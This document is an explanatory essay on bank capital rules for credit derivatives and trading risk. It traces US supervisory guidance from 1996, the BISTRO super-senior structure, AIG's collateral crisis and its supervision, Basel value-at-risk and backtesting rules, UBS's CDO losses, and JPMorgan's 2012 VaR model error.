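A conduit let a bank move loans off its balance sheet while keeping most of the risk, whereas a credit default swap let it keep a loan and pay someone else to take the risk. American supervisors wrote their first guidance on these contracts in August 1996, when few banks other than dealers used them. In *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis*, the finance economist René Stulz (2009) puts the market at about $180 billion in 1998 and $57 trillion in June 2008, measured by the debt the contracts covered.

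### The guidance of 1996 and 1997

The OCC's *Credit Derivatives* (1996), a bulletin to national banks, called the products "new and largely untested". The agency expected clear capital and accounting rules to lag behind the products. The main technical difficulty it identified was that nobody had a long record of defaults, or of how often defaults occurred together, so a seller of protection could not measure its risk precisely. Sellers would rarely have to pay, but the payments could be large.

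The OCC asked directors and senior managers to oversee the business, and wanted banks to review credit derivatives as they would any new product. It asked banks selling protection to study the borrower as thoroughly as if they were making the loan, after checking their existing loans for concentrations. Banks buying protection were to examine the seller's finances and prefer sellers unlikely to fail at the same time as the borrower. Dealers were to run stress tests, which estimate losses in a very bad market. The OCC also asked banks to plan for the cash they would need if their contracts required them to post collateral (cash or securities handed over to guarantee payment), the kind of demand that brought down AIG twelve years later.

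But the OCC set no limit on how much protection a bank could sell and no minimum collateral. It did not ask banks to report their positions, or to pool their default records, which might have started to fill the gap in the data. It left capital requirements to case-by-case review. The bulletin also applied only to national banks, although insurers and hedge funds could sell swaps too.

Three days later the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance for Credit Derivatives* (1996) gave examiners a more definite capital rule, which treated a swap as a guarantee. If a bank bought full protection on a $100 million company loan from another bank in a rich country, the loan took on the seller's 20% risk weight, and the buyer's capital requirement fell from $8 million to $1.6 million. The seller had to hold $8 million, as if it had made the loan itself, so together the two banks needed $9.6 million, more than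 before the trade. The buyer's requirement did not fall if the seller was an ordinary company with a 100% risk weight, or if the contract left the buyer with much of the risk, for example by paying out only after a large loss.

The Federal Reserve issued its own guidance in 1996, including on the capital treatment of swaps that banks held alongside their loans. In June 1997 it addressed swaps held for trading. American Banker's *Capital Briefs* reported that banks covered by the Fed's market-risk rules had to use their own models to set capital for these swaps and hold additional capital in case a trading partner defaulted.

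A month later the Federal Reserve was blunter in *Risk Management and Capital Adequacy of Exposures Arising from Secondary Market Credit* (1997), a letter from its head of supervision, Richard Spillenkothen. He wrote that the capital rules "do not fully capture the economic substance" of the risks in securitization, credit derivatives and similar business. He also observed that banks usually wrote their liquidity lines for securitizations as short-term commitments to avoid a capital requirement. Supervisors put a 10% factor on such lines seven years later.

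Spillenkothen's remedy was to have examiners check that each bank held enough capital for its real risks, tested itself against "worst case" scenarios and did not rely too heavily on other people's credit analysis. If a bank fell short, they were to lower its supervisory rating and have it draw up a plan to raise its capital. Examiners therefore had to correct for a rule that their own agency considered inadequate. An examiner who wanted more capital than the rule required had to persuade the bank that its risk was larger than it claimed, using the same thin default data that the OCC had described.

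### BISTRO and the super-senior slice

J.P. Morgan lent mainly to financially sound companies, and the 1988 rule made those loans unprofitable. According to Euromoney's *How the structured credit revolution started*, Bill Demchak, the bank's head of structured finance, took charge of its loan portfolio in 1997 and asked two colleagues, Blythe Masters and Andrew Feldstein, to find a way to free the capital tied up in it. They came up with the Broad Index Secured Trust Offering, or BISTRO.

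An ordinary securitization was expensive because investors had to put up money for the whole pool of loans, and selling a client's loan could upset the client. In a BISTRO deal, the bank kept the loans and bought default protection on them from a separate company. That company sold notes to investors and put the money into US Treasury bonds, which it could use to pay for defaults. The notes covered only a small part of the pool because the bank expected only a small part to default.

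J.P. Morgan kept the top 85% of the risk, which ranked above even the AAA notes. This was the origin of the super-senior slice. Its calculated value at risk was zero. In 1997 the bank did two such deals of about $10 billion each and kept roughly $8.5 billion of super-senior risk in each. Under the ordinary 100% risk weight, each slice would have required about $680 million of capital, so each deal would have freed little.

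J.P. Morgan had to price each slice to do these deals for clients, so it built a model of how defaults are correlated. The first deals had hedged loans the bank already owned, but its staff then used the model to assemble pools for profit.

### The 1999 statement

On November 15, 1999, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published a joint interpretation of the capital rules for these deals. In their main example, a bank with $5 billion of corporate loans buys protection on the whole portfolio from a separate company, which sells $400 million of notes and pledges $400 million of Treasury bonds to the bank. The bonds cover the first $400 million of losses, apart from any absorbed first by a small cash reserve that may build up, and the bank keeps the remaining $4.6 billion of risk.

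| Treatment of the $5 billion portfolio | Calculation | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5 billion × 100% × 8% | $400 million |
| Protected, ordinary weight on the retained risk | $4.6 billion × 100% × 8% | $368 million |
| Protected, 20% weight on the retained risk | $4.6 billion × 20% × 8% | $73.6 million |

The two agencies offered the 20% weight only to banks that met a list of conditions:

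- The bank had to sell a substantial amount of notes to investors, with a top class rated AAA.
- It had to show that it had passed virtually all of the credit risk to others. If it kept a first-loss piece, this could be no larger than a reasonable estimate of expected losses.
- It had to run stress tests showing that the notes would protect it, and have credible internal systems for grading loans and calculating its own capital needs.
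- It had to publish the size of the deal, the capital it saved and the effect on its remaining risks.
- Agency staff reviewed each deal separately, and the agencies could raise the requirement if the loans deteriorated.

A bank that rescued its noteholders from losses would normally lose the lower risk weight. The deals did not reduce the capital required under the leverage ratio, because the loans stayed on the balance sheet. When a bank kept the first losses and bought protection on the rest from another bank, the agencies required it to calculate capital in two ways and hold the higher amount. Suppose the bank kept losses up to 1% of the portfolio, or $50 million. The first calculation required a dollar of capital for each dollar of that piece, or $50 million. The second required 8% of the piece ($4 million) plus 8% of the $4.55 billion of senior risk after a 20% weight ($72.8 million),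 so the bank needed $76.8 million.

This was careful work, and the 20% weight is defensible for company loans. If each defaulting borrower repays 40 cents on the dollar, more than 13% of the portfolio must default before the bank loses anything on its retained slice. The statement also relied on more than a credit rating, unlike the recourse rule that followed two years later.

However, the bank kept 92% of the portfolio, and the claim that it had transferred "virtually all" of the risk was true only if severe recessions were as rare as the bank's analysis implied. The agencies asked for stress tests under "scenarios appropriate to the specific transaction" but did not specify any, so the bank chose its own.

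The other weak point was a second way to get the same 20% weight. A bank that failed the conditions could buy protection on its senior slice from another bank in a rich country, without a AAA note or a stress test. Normally this moved the capital requirement to the seller, so the trade saved capital overall only if the risk ended up with a firm that had no such requirement.

### What AIG sold

AIG Financial Products, a London-based subsidiary of the insurer AIG, was such a firm. AIG's AAA rating backed the unit's promises until 2005. *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the government's rescue fund, dates the unit's first credit default swap to 1998, with J.P. Morgan as the counterparty. By 2007 the unit had sold $527 billion of protection, nearly all of it on super-senior slices.

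European banks had bought $379 billion of this protection, or 72%, to cut their required capital. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called these deals a "balance sheet rental". The panel gives the example of a European bank with $1 billion of loans and an $80 million capital requirement. The bank splits the loans into an $80 million junior tranche and a $920 million senior tranche, and buys protection on the senior tranche from Banque AIG, a French bank that the unit owned. Because the seller is a bank, the senior tranche gets a 20% risk weight, and the capital needed for it falls from about $74 million to about $15 million. Banque AIG then passed the risk to its parent through matching contracts. If all $379 billion had been company loans, the banks' requirements would have fallen by about $24 billion. The true figure was lower, because some of the pools held home loans, which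 already had a lower weight.

Another $149 billion of swaps, not sold for capital relief, covered company debt and the super-senior slices of CDOs made largely of mortgage securities. AIG started selling the CDO swaps in 2004. These CDOs had the structure J.P. Morgan had used for its loans, but a portfolio of loans to large companies covers many industries and countries, while most of the mortgages depended on American house prices. AIG nevertheless took comfort from the AAA ratings of the slices below its own. Stulz notes that Moody's put the five-year default rate of AAA company debt at 0.09%, but a record of company defaults contained little evidence about a nationwide fall in house prices.

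AIG noticed that mortgage lending was getting worse, and in December 2005 it decided to stop selling swaps on CDOs with subprime loans. It did not hedge the ones it had already sold, apart from some small trades in 2006. The managers of some CDOs could replace old securities with new ones, so loans from 2006 and 2007 continued to enter pools that AIG had insured earlier. In September 2008 the CDO swaps covered $72 billion, of which $55 billion had some exposure to subprime mortgages.

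### How the collateral calls worked

AIG's contracts could require it to hand over cash long before any CDO defaulted. Suppose it had sold protection on $1 billion of a CDO, and dealers would now pay only 70 cents on the dollar for that slice. The buyer of protection could demand up to $300 million as collateral, even though the CDO had not missed a payment. The amount depended on the CDO's market value and rating, and it rose as AIG's own rating fell.

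These terms could create a spiral. Falling prices led to collateral calls and reported losses, which made the rating agencies doubt AIG. A downgrade led to further calls. AIG's model estimated defaults but did not include this spiral. On a call with investors in August 2007, the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, said it was hard to imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions". The first collateral demands arrived that summer, and AIG replied that a frozen market was distorting prices.

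By August 2008 AIG had posted $16.5 billion in collateral. All three major rating agencies downgraded it on September 15, the day Lehman Brothers failed. The next day it owed another $14.5 billion, which it did not have. The Federal Reserve lent it the money, and government support eventually reached $182 billion. The unit's first loss from a missed payment, $15 million, came in the last quarter of 2008. The Congressional Oversight Panel attributes the damage to 125 of roughly 44,000 contracts.

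AIG's securities lending also drained its cash. Its life insurers lent out securities in return for cash, and from late 2005 AIG put much of that cash into mortgage securities. Borrowers could return the securities and reclaim their cash at any time, and in the second half of September 2008 they asked for about $24 billion back. Stulz points out that by the end of that month AIG had lost $32 billion on its own investments, more than the losses it had reported on its swaps. The panel still considers the swaps the main cause and thinks they would probably have brought the company down on their own. The timing supports the panel's view, since borrowers rushed to get their cash back after news of the swap unit's troubles.

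### What the Office of Thrift Supervision examined

When AIG opened a savings bank in 2000, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) became the federal supervisor of the whole group. The bank held about 0.14% of the group's assets, but the OTS saw its main task as protecting it, and judged the rest of AIG by whether it might harm the bank. State regulators examined the insurance companies. Nobody else oversaw AIG's swap unit as a whole, because Congress had exempted most swaps from regulation in 2000, after a long dispute over the powers of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

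The OTS began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses, including the London unit, in 2004, the year AIG started to insure mortgage CDOs. It made recommendations about risk management, financial reporting and governance. In January 2007 the French bank regulator accepted OTS supervision as equivalent to European supervision, which freed the unit from most oversight by British and other European authorities. Later that year the OTS recommended that the unit review its model's assumptions. It cut AIG's supervisory rating in March 2008, after the company's auditor had found serious weaknesses in how AIG valued the swaps. The OTS took its most forceful step on September 16, the day of the rescue, when it restricted dealings between the savings bank and the rest of the group.

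OTS staff told the panel that the swap business lay outside the agency's authority, but the panel concluded that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risk. Scott Polakoff, the agency's former acting director, later said the OTS should have told AIG before December 2005 to stop selling the swaps and start shrinking the portfolio. OTS officials said they had reviewed the models but admitted they had not understood how the collateral terms could affect AIG's cash.

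Texas insurance regulators did better with AIG's securities lending. They discovered the mortgage investments in mid-2007, demanded monthly reports and pressed AIG to wind the program down. It shrank from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008. They also told the OTS about the program in November 2007, but the OTS did not follow up. New York's regulators had seen the same investments a year before Texas, but raised no objection because the securities were rated AAA.

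The Congressional Oversight Panel thought a stronger supervisor was unlikely to have prevented the collapse, since AIG's own managers did not understand the risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put more blame on the law. It argued that if regulators had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves and could not have signed contracts that required collateral.

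The reserve requirement in the commission's argument works even when nobody foresees the loss, but it has to be large enough. At the 20% weight that the recourse rule gave AAA securitizations, a bank would have had to hold about $1.2 billion of capital against AIG's $72 billion of CDO swaps. AIG's market losses on them reached $33 billion by the end of September 2008. Citigroup, which bank supervisors did oversee, reported about $18 billion of losses on subprime CDOs for 2007, and the Swiss bank UBS also lost heavily on super-senior slices. A ban on collateral clauses would have helped AIG more, though fewer customers might then have bought its swaps.

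### The campaign against unconfirmed trades

While AIG was insuring CDOs, the New York Fed was working on a backlog of unconfirmed trades in the same market. Traders usually agreed on a swap by telephone or electronic message, and their firms' back offices then exchanged a signed document confirming the terms. Many did this by fax and could not keep up. *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 14 large dealers had a total of 153,860 unconfirmed trades at the end of September 2005, 63% of them more than 30 days old.

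Hedge funds made the backlog of unconfirmed trades worse. A fund that wanted to leave a trade early often transferred its side to another dealer without telling the original one. The original dealer might learn of the change only when a quarterly payment arrived from a firm it did not recognize. These transfers made up 13% of the dealers' trades in September 2005 but 40% of the trades that had long gone unconfirmed. Until both sides confirmed a trade, one might have recorded it as $10 million and the other as $20 million without either knowing. Only two of the eight dealers the GAO interviewed reported losing $1 million or more on such an error, but a big default could have led to chaotic disputes.

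Bank supervisors had known about the backlogs at individual banks since late 2003. No dealer could end the transfers alone, because the hedge funds would have traded with a competitor. On September 15, 2005, the New York Fed met with the 14 dealers and with American and foreign supervisors. GlobalCapital's *Dealers Look To Muscle Hedge Funds Over Confirmations* reported that the New York Fed asked the dealers to propose their own remedies. In a letter to its president, Timothy Geithner, the Major Dealers (2005) promised to cut their old unconfirmed trades by 30% within four months. They also agreed to refuse transfers without written consent, to require active clients to confirm trades electronically and to send supervisors monthly figures.

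The campaign cut the number of trades unconfirmed after 30 days by 94%, to about 5,500, by the end of October 2006. Supervisors had brought nearly all of the big dealers together, found a problem that could be counted and set dates for solving it. The dealers also wanted it solved, which must have made agreement easier.

The monthly figures covered trades, confirmations, settlements and failed settlements. They left out how much protection each firm had sold, on what debt, and how much cash it would owe if prices fell. AIG was not one of the 14 dealers. Even if it had been, a contract that it confirmed on time but could not afford would have counted as a success, and the 125 contracts that ruined it would have been hard to notice among the roughly 130,000 trades the 14 made in a single month.

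Supervisors had some information about exposures from other sources. During the campaign, Geithner estimated that the ten largest American banks had about $600 billion of potential credit risk from derivatives of all kinds, roughly 175% of their core capital, according to American Banker's *Credit Derivative Market's Growth Slowed in 2d Half*. *Stress Testing Is Key in New Era of Complex Derivatives*, by the lawyer James Hamilton (2007), notes that Geithner also warned that the new products had made potential risk harder to assess. But an estimate for ten banks could not show how much risk had collected at an insurer. The GAO reviewed only operational risk and left aside the concerns it had heard about wider dangers to the financial system.

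### The defence of the swaps

Stulz argues that the swap market "worked remarkably well" in the crisis. Trading stayed fairly liquid for about a year after July 2007. The hardest test came when Lehman Brothers defaulted. The industry's central registry held swaps covering $72 billion of Lehman's debt, and sellers had to pay just over 91 cents on the dollar. That implies payments of about $66 billion, and the rumored sums were much larger. Only $5.2 billion changed hands through the registry, because most firms had both bought and sold protection on Lehman. A dealer that had sold $5 billion of protection and bought $4.8 billion, for example, owed only the payout on the $200 million difference.

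The 2005 campaign probably helped, because firms can net their trades only if they agree on what the trades are. Stulz credits the New York Fed with significant success in clearing up the paperwork, although JPMorgan Chase still found many unconfirmed swaps at Bear Stearns after taking it over in 2008.

Stulz also thinks that AIG was a special case. A dealer that sells protection normally buys similar protection elsewhere, so its gains and losses roughly cancel out, but AIG only sold it. Stulz does not find it strange that AIG and the OTS saw little danger, given how rarely AAA debt had defaulted.

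Stulz acknowledges that even a dealer with perfectly matched positions can spread losses if it fails, because its customers all have to replace their contracts at once in a panicky market. Collateral cannot fully protect against a sudden default. On the last working day before Lehman's bankruptcy, insuring $10 million of its debt for a year cost about $700,000, but the payout was more than $9 million. Collateral agreements also covered only 63% of derivatives contracts in 2007, up from 30% in 2003.

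Banks made little use of swaps to spread the risk of their loans, the benefit that supervisors had emphasized in 1996. Stulz and two co-authors found that the 23 American bank holding companies with credit derivatives in 2005 had used them to hedge an average of 2% of their loans. About 98% of their credit derivative positions came from their business as dealers.

AIG's portfolio is a rough test of the judgment supervisors made in 1999. The company sold super-senior protection on both kinds of pool, and both were under the same management and went through the same crisis. By the time of the rescue, the $379 billion of swaps it had sold to European banks, mostly on company loans and ordinary home loans, had required less than $500 million of collateral. The $72 billion of swaps on CDOs had required about $32 billion by the end of that month. The comparison is imperfect because the contracts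 also differed in their terms.

Even the swaps that had caused AIG little trouble added to the pressure for a rescue. If AIG had gone bankrupt, the European banks would have lost their protection and the low risk weights it gave them on hundreds of billions of dollars of loans, in a month when hardly anyone could raise new capital. New York Fed officials discussed that danger by email on September 14, two days before the government rescued AIG.

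## Bank models for trading risk

Supervisors set the risk weights for loans and securitized tranches, but let banks use their own models for positions held for trading. A bank's trading book contains securities and derivatives that it plans to resell soon or holds to profit from short-term price changes, along with their hedges. By the end of 1997, large banks in the Group of Ten countries had to hold capital against falls in the market prices of these positions. They could calculate this capital with a standard method or, if their supervisor approved, with their own value-at-risk model. The American agencies published their version of the rule in September 1996 (OCC, 1996). By 2007, some trading books held tens of billions of dollars of super-senior CDO tranches, the kind of risk that ruined AIG.

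### The 1996 formula

The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) fixed the main settings and left the type of model to the bank. Every day the bank had to estimate the loss that its positions should exceed over ten trading days in only 1 case in 100, using at least a year of past prices. It could estimate a one-day figure and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The capital requirement was then:

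Capital = the higher of (a) the previous day's value at risk and (b) *m* × the average value at risk of the past 60 business days, where *m* is at least 3

If the 60-day average is $100 million and *m* is 3, the bank needs $300 million of capital, or the latest daily figure if that is higher. To combine the $300 million with the requirement for loans, the bank multiplies it by 12.5 (one divided by 8%) and adds the resulting $3.75 billion to its risk-weighted assets.

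The averaging makes the requirement change slowly. If markets turn turbulent and the daily figure jumps to $200 million and stays there, the average rises by about $1.7 million a day and the requirement by $5 million a day. The bank therefore has 60 business days before the requirement reaches $600 million.

Most models in 1996 tracked market-wide changes, such as moves in the general level of interest rates. A bank therefore needed additional capital for "specific risk", the chance that one issuer's securities fall when the market does not, for instance after a default. The standard charge was zero for government debt, up to 1.6% of market value for investment-grade debt and 8% for most other debt.

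Banks wanted to model this risk too, but they gave the committee little evidence that their models captured defaults. At first the committee let them use their models only if they held at least half the standard charge. It dropped that floor in 1997, according to the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2012), and told banks to multiply their modeled specific risk by 4 rather than 3 until they could show that their models captured defaults and other sudden events. If specific risk made up $20 million of the $100 million in the example, the bank needed $320 million.

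The change mattered most for securities whose prices hardly moved. The standard charge on $1 billion of AAA securities with more than two years to maturity was $16 million, and the old floor would have kept the charge at or above $8 million. If prices had barely moved in the past year's data, a model would produce a charge close to zero, and multiplying it by 4 made little difference.

### Why supervisors accepted the models

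In April 1993 the committee had proposed only a standard method, which sorted positions into categories, applied fixed charges and added up the results. This ignores that losses in one market often coincide with gains in another. If a bank has $60 million of risk in interest rates and $60 million in currencies, the sum is $120 million, but if the two are independent the combined risk is about $85 million (the square root of 60² + 60²). Banks objected that they already had better systems and would have to run a cruder one just for their supervisors. Two years later the committee granted their request to use their own models, as the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) recounts.

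The committee wrote that extreme price moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatility and correlations "can change abruptly", and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It relied on the multiplier to cover these weaknesses and to turn a ten-day loss estimate into a capital cushion for a long period of bad markets. Many banks called a multiplier of 3 too high, and some thought their models were precise enough to need none. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* gives the argument for the multiplier, which is that a simple multiple spares banks and supervisors from having to model events that nobody has yet observed. Some banks already scaled up their ten-day estimates to a full year when they allocated capital internally, which implies a factor of five.

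A multiplier works well if the model misjudges all risks by a similar proportion, but it adds no capital for a risk the model leaves out. The committee also required stress tests, including replays of the 1987 stock market crash and the 1994 fall in bond prices, but did not use the results in the capital formula.

Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed a "pre-commitment" approach that would let supervisors avoid judging banks' models. A bank would state the most it expected to lose on trading over the next quarter and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would face a penalty, such as a fine or a higher capital requirement. A bank that committed $300 million and lost $350 million, for example, might pay a fine in proportion to the extra $50 million. A low figure would let the bank hold less capital but raise the chance of a penalty, so the bank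 would have a reason to use everything it knew when setting the figure, including things an examiner could not check.

The Federal Reserve asked for public comment on the idea in July 1995, and a group of large banks later tried it in a pilot, but supervisors never adopted it. Its main weakness is that the penalty falls on a bank that has just lost a lot of money, when supervisors will be least willing to weaken it further. A bank close to failure also has little reason to fear a fine that it may not survive to pay.

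### Testing the models against results

Supervisors kept a milder form of the same incentive, known as backtesting. Each day a bank compares its trading result with the loss its model gave for a one-day, 99% value at risk. A day on which the loss is larger counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tied the multiplier to the count:

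| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital on a $100 million average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | $300 million |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | $340 million |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | $350 million |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | $365 million |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | $375 million |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | $385 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | $400 million |

The committee chose three zones because no single cutoff separates good models from bad ones. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions through bad luck. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so produces twice as many exceptions as it should, has a 43.9% chance of landing in the green zone. A bank in the yellow zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid the increase. In the red zone the increase was nearly automatic, although the committee made allowance for rare cases in which a sudden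 shift in markets caused all the exceptions at once.

The table counts the days on which losses exceeded the model's figure, regardless of the amount, so a loss $1 over the figure and a loss $1 billion over it each add one exception. The committee told supervisors to worry more about large excess losses, but even the worst result in the table raised the requirement by only a third, unless the supervisor withdrew approval of the model.

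The test also prescribed no response to a model with too few exceptions. Between 1998 and the middle of 2007 UBS reported none, when an accurate model would have produced about 20. Evidently, either its model was too cautious for those markets or customer fees were hiding trading losses, a distortion the committee had warned about. Either way, the lack of exceptions was poor evidence that the model measured risk well.

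After the crisis began, Risk magazine's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* collected the exception counts for 2007. Banks that report VAR at 95% confidence should expect about three exceptions a quarter, and banks that report at 99% should expect fewer than one.

| Bank | Level of the model | First half of 2007 | Third quarter of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 7 |
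| Bear Stearns | 95% | 1 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 0 | 3 |

In a single quarter, UBS had more exceptions than it takes to reach the red zone over a whole year. Lehman Brothers, which failed a year later, had exactly the number an accurate model would produce. The test could catch a model that got daily price swings wrong, but it gave no warning about a firm with too much debt and too many assets it could not sell.

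### How UBS lost track of $50 billion

In January 2008 the Swiss Federal Banking Commission began investigating UBS's losses on American mortgages, and it required the bank to conduct its own inquiry first. UBS published a summary of its findings for shareholders on April 18, and that September the commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's account in all relevant respects. By the middle of 2008 UBS had written down $42.8 billion. About $21.7 billion of that came from super-senior CDO slices, which both the bank and its regulators had regarded as nearly free of risk.

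UBS's CDO desk bought mortgage securities, packaged them into CDOs and sold most of the slices to investors. The super-senior slices paid so little interest that few investors wanted them, so the desk kept them and bought more from third parties. These purchases made up $20.8 billion of the $50 billion UBS held, according to the shareholder report quoted in Felix Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The trade made money because UBS, with its AA+ rating, borrowed cheaply and funded its traders on the same easy terms as every other business in the bank. The margin on each dollar was tiny, so the desk needed a huge position to earn much.

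The desk protected many of these slices against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, because it had studied past price movements and concluded that the slices would never lose more. On a $1 billion slice, a 3% hedge pays out at most $30 million, so a 10% fall in price would still cost UBS $70 million. The bank's systems counted the position as fully hedged, so it added nothing to the bank's value at risk. Reports to senior managers showed only positions net of hedges and therefore left these slices out. Such trades caused about 63% of the super-senior losses by the end of 2007.

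Risk magazine's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* notes that the bank based its value at risk and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth". UBS had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Its five years of data exceeded the one year that the 1996 rule required, but they included no housing slump.

Illiquidity was a separate problem, because a ten-day value at risk assumes that the bank can sell or hedge a position within about ten days. UBS's traders were wrongly convinced that they could sell $50 billion of super-senior slices at short notice. The unit that managed the bank's cash reserve also wrongly expected to sell other AAA securities within a month at an acceptable price, and lost $1.99 billion. The rule put positions in the trading book mainly according to the bank's intention to resell them, but by 2007 the desk was keeping the super-senior slices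 as a long-term investment.

Even with good data and liquid markets, value at risk would have been a poor measure for such slices, because it leaves out the size of losses beyond its threshold. Suppose a bank sells insurance that usually earns $500,000 over ten days but has a 0.9% chance of costing $100 million. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. If the bank doubles the same bet, the figure stays at zero. If it instead makes two such bets that are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1.8%, and value at risk jumps to $99.5 million, so the bank gets a lower figure by concentrating its risk.

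Even at the standard charge of 1.6%, $50 billion of AAA slices would have required only $800 million of capital, under 4% of what UBS lost on them. The regulator found that international practice had allowed the bank to hold little capital against them.

The commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took these risks to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers saw the danger and ignored it. UBS's research analysts published pessimistic assessments of subprime loans, but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses. Internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could suddenly wipe out the lower slices of a CDO. The committee asked for a deeper analysis, which arrived after the crisis had started. As late as May 2007, managers in the business were planning for growth that would need much higher value-at-risk limits.

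The capital rule made it easier for UBS to build up its exposure to American housing but did not force it to. Some competitors had started to cut their exposure in the third quarter of 2006. UBS had no limit on the face value of most such positions, and a simple limit would have stopped the buildup whatever the model estimated.

In its report for the first quarter of 2008, UBS stopped including its American mortgage positions in value at risk, calling the measure inadequate for assets it could not readily sell. Its ten-day value at risk fell from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, according to Risk's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. Losses still exceeded the model's estimate on 11 days that quarter.

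### The danger of a shared measure

A different criticism applies even to a model that measures one bank's risk correctly. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and six co-authors, including Charles Goodhart and Hyun Song Shin, made it in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), a comment on the draft of the new capital rules. Value-at-risk models treat price swings as independent of banks' own actions. But prices move because people trade, and if many firms use similar models, the models will prompt them to trade in the same direction at the same time.

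Suppose ten banks each own $10 billion of the same bonds, whose price typically moves 0.5% a day. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, each bank's one-day, 99% value at risk is 2.33 × 0.5% × $10 billion, or about $117 million, just under its internal limit of $120 million. If the bonds' volatility doubles, value at risk rises to $233 million. To get back under the limit, each bank has to sell nearly half its holding, so together they sell almost $50 billion of bonds at once. Prices fall, measured volatility rises again and the banks have to sell more. In quiet times the reverse happens, because low measured risk lets banks take bigger positions.

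The economists concluded that the rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. They also argued that value at risk was a poor choice when better measures existed, and that common forecasting methods underestimate how often different assets fall together.

The 60-day average in the 1996 formula softens this effect by making a bank's capital requirement rise gradually. But the same amendment required banks to tie their traders' limits to the model, and those limits can force sales within a day. Backtesting adds pressure by raising the multiplier just after a run of losses.

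The finance economist Philippe Jorion, however, studied the trading results of large American banks before the crisis and found that they had little tendency to rise and fall together, which suggested that the banks held different positions. But the results came from mostly calm years, so his study had the same weakness as the models. In 2007 the big CDO dealers turned out to have the same exposure, although in mortgages the problem was often that nobody could sell, rather than that everyone did.

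The Basel Committee kept most of the 1996 framework in Basel II, and its 2005 revision mainly tightened the treatment of specific risk. The committee had known since 1996 that correlations could shift suddenly, but it treated this as a flaw in forecasts that a multiplier could offset, whereas Danielsson and his co-authors were describing shifts caused by the rule itself.

American agencies received a similar objection when they consulted on new trading rules in 2011. A commenter wrote that value at risk may encourage banks to take more risk in good times and less in bad ones. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that they shared the concern and that a new "stressed" measure addressed it.

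### Stressed value at risk and expected shortfall

The Basel Committee introduced the stressed measure in a 2009 package. Its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* acknowledged that the 1996 rule "does not capture some key risks". A bank now calculates value at risk twice for the same positions, once with recent prices and once with prices from a year of severe stress, and holds capital for both. If the two averages are $100 million and $250 million and both multipliers are 3, the requirement is $1.05 billion instead of $300 million. The stressed figure does not shrink after a few years of quiet markets, so a bank has less room to expand its positions in those periods than before.

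The package also added a charge for defaults and downgrades on ordinary bonds and credit default swaps. It stopped banks from using their own models of specific risk for most securitizations, and it set higher standard charges for CDOs built from other securitizations. The American rules took effect in January 2013 and used formulas instead of credit ratings because of the Dodd-Frank Act. Some banks complained that the two value-at-risk figures overlapped, and the agencies replied that the overlap was a prudent margin.

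In 2016 the committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, as the main measure. For the insurance bet described earlier, with its 0.9% chance of losing $100 million, expected shortfall is about $36 million, compared with a value at risk of zero. If trading results follow a bell curve, the two measures give almost the same figure, so the change matters mainly for positions with rare, large losses. The 2016 standard also measures losses over periods longer than ten days for assets that are hard to sell, and bars banks from using their own models for securitizations in the trading book.

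Expected shortfall can only average losses that appear in the data or that the model can generate. In 2006, a bank with no housing slump in its sample would have got a low figure under either measure, which is why the new standard also requires data from a stressed period. Countries have been slow to adopt the standard, partly because each fears putting its banks at a disadvantage. Supervisors kept backtesting. After UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, it reported three exceptions in one quarter on inherited positions, according to Risk's *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions*. Two more would have raised its multiplier.

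### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase had a better reputation for managing risk than almost any other large bank. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, also traded credit derivatives from London. Those trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

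In January 2012 the office's value at risk exceeded its limit by enough to push the whole bank over its own limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit and rushed the approval of a new model that the office had been developing. The new model cut the office's figure by about half, which ended the breach without any sale of positions. The bank did not lower the limit to match, and the traders used the new room to take more risk.

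An arithmetic mistake caused part of the drop, JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013. The model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next. A spreadsheet was supposed to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 2.0% to 2.2%, the relative change should be 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 4.8%. Staff also copied data into the spreadsheets by hand. On April 13, 2012, the bank reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. On May 10 it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

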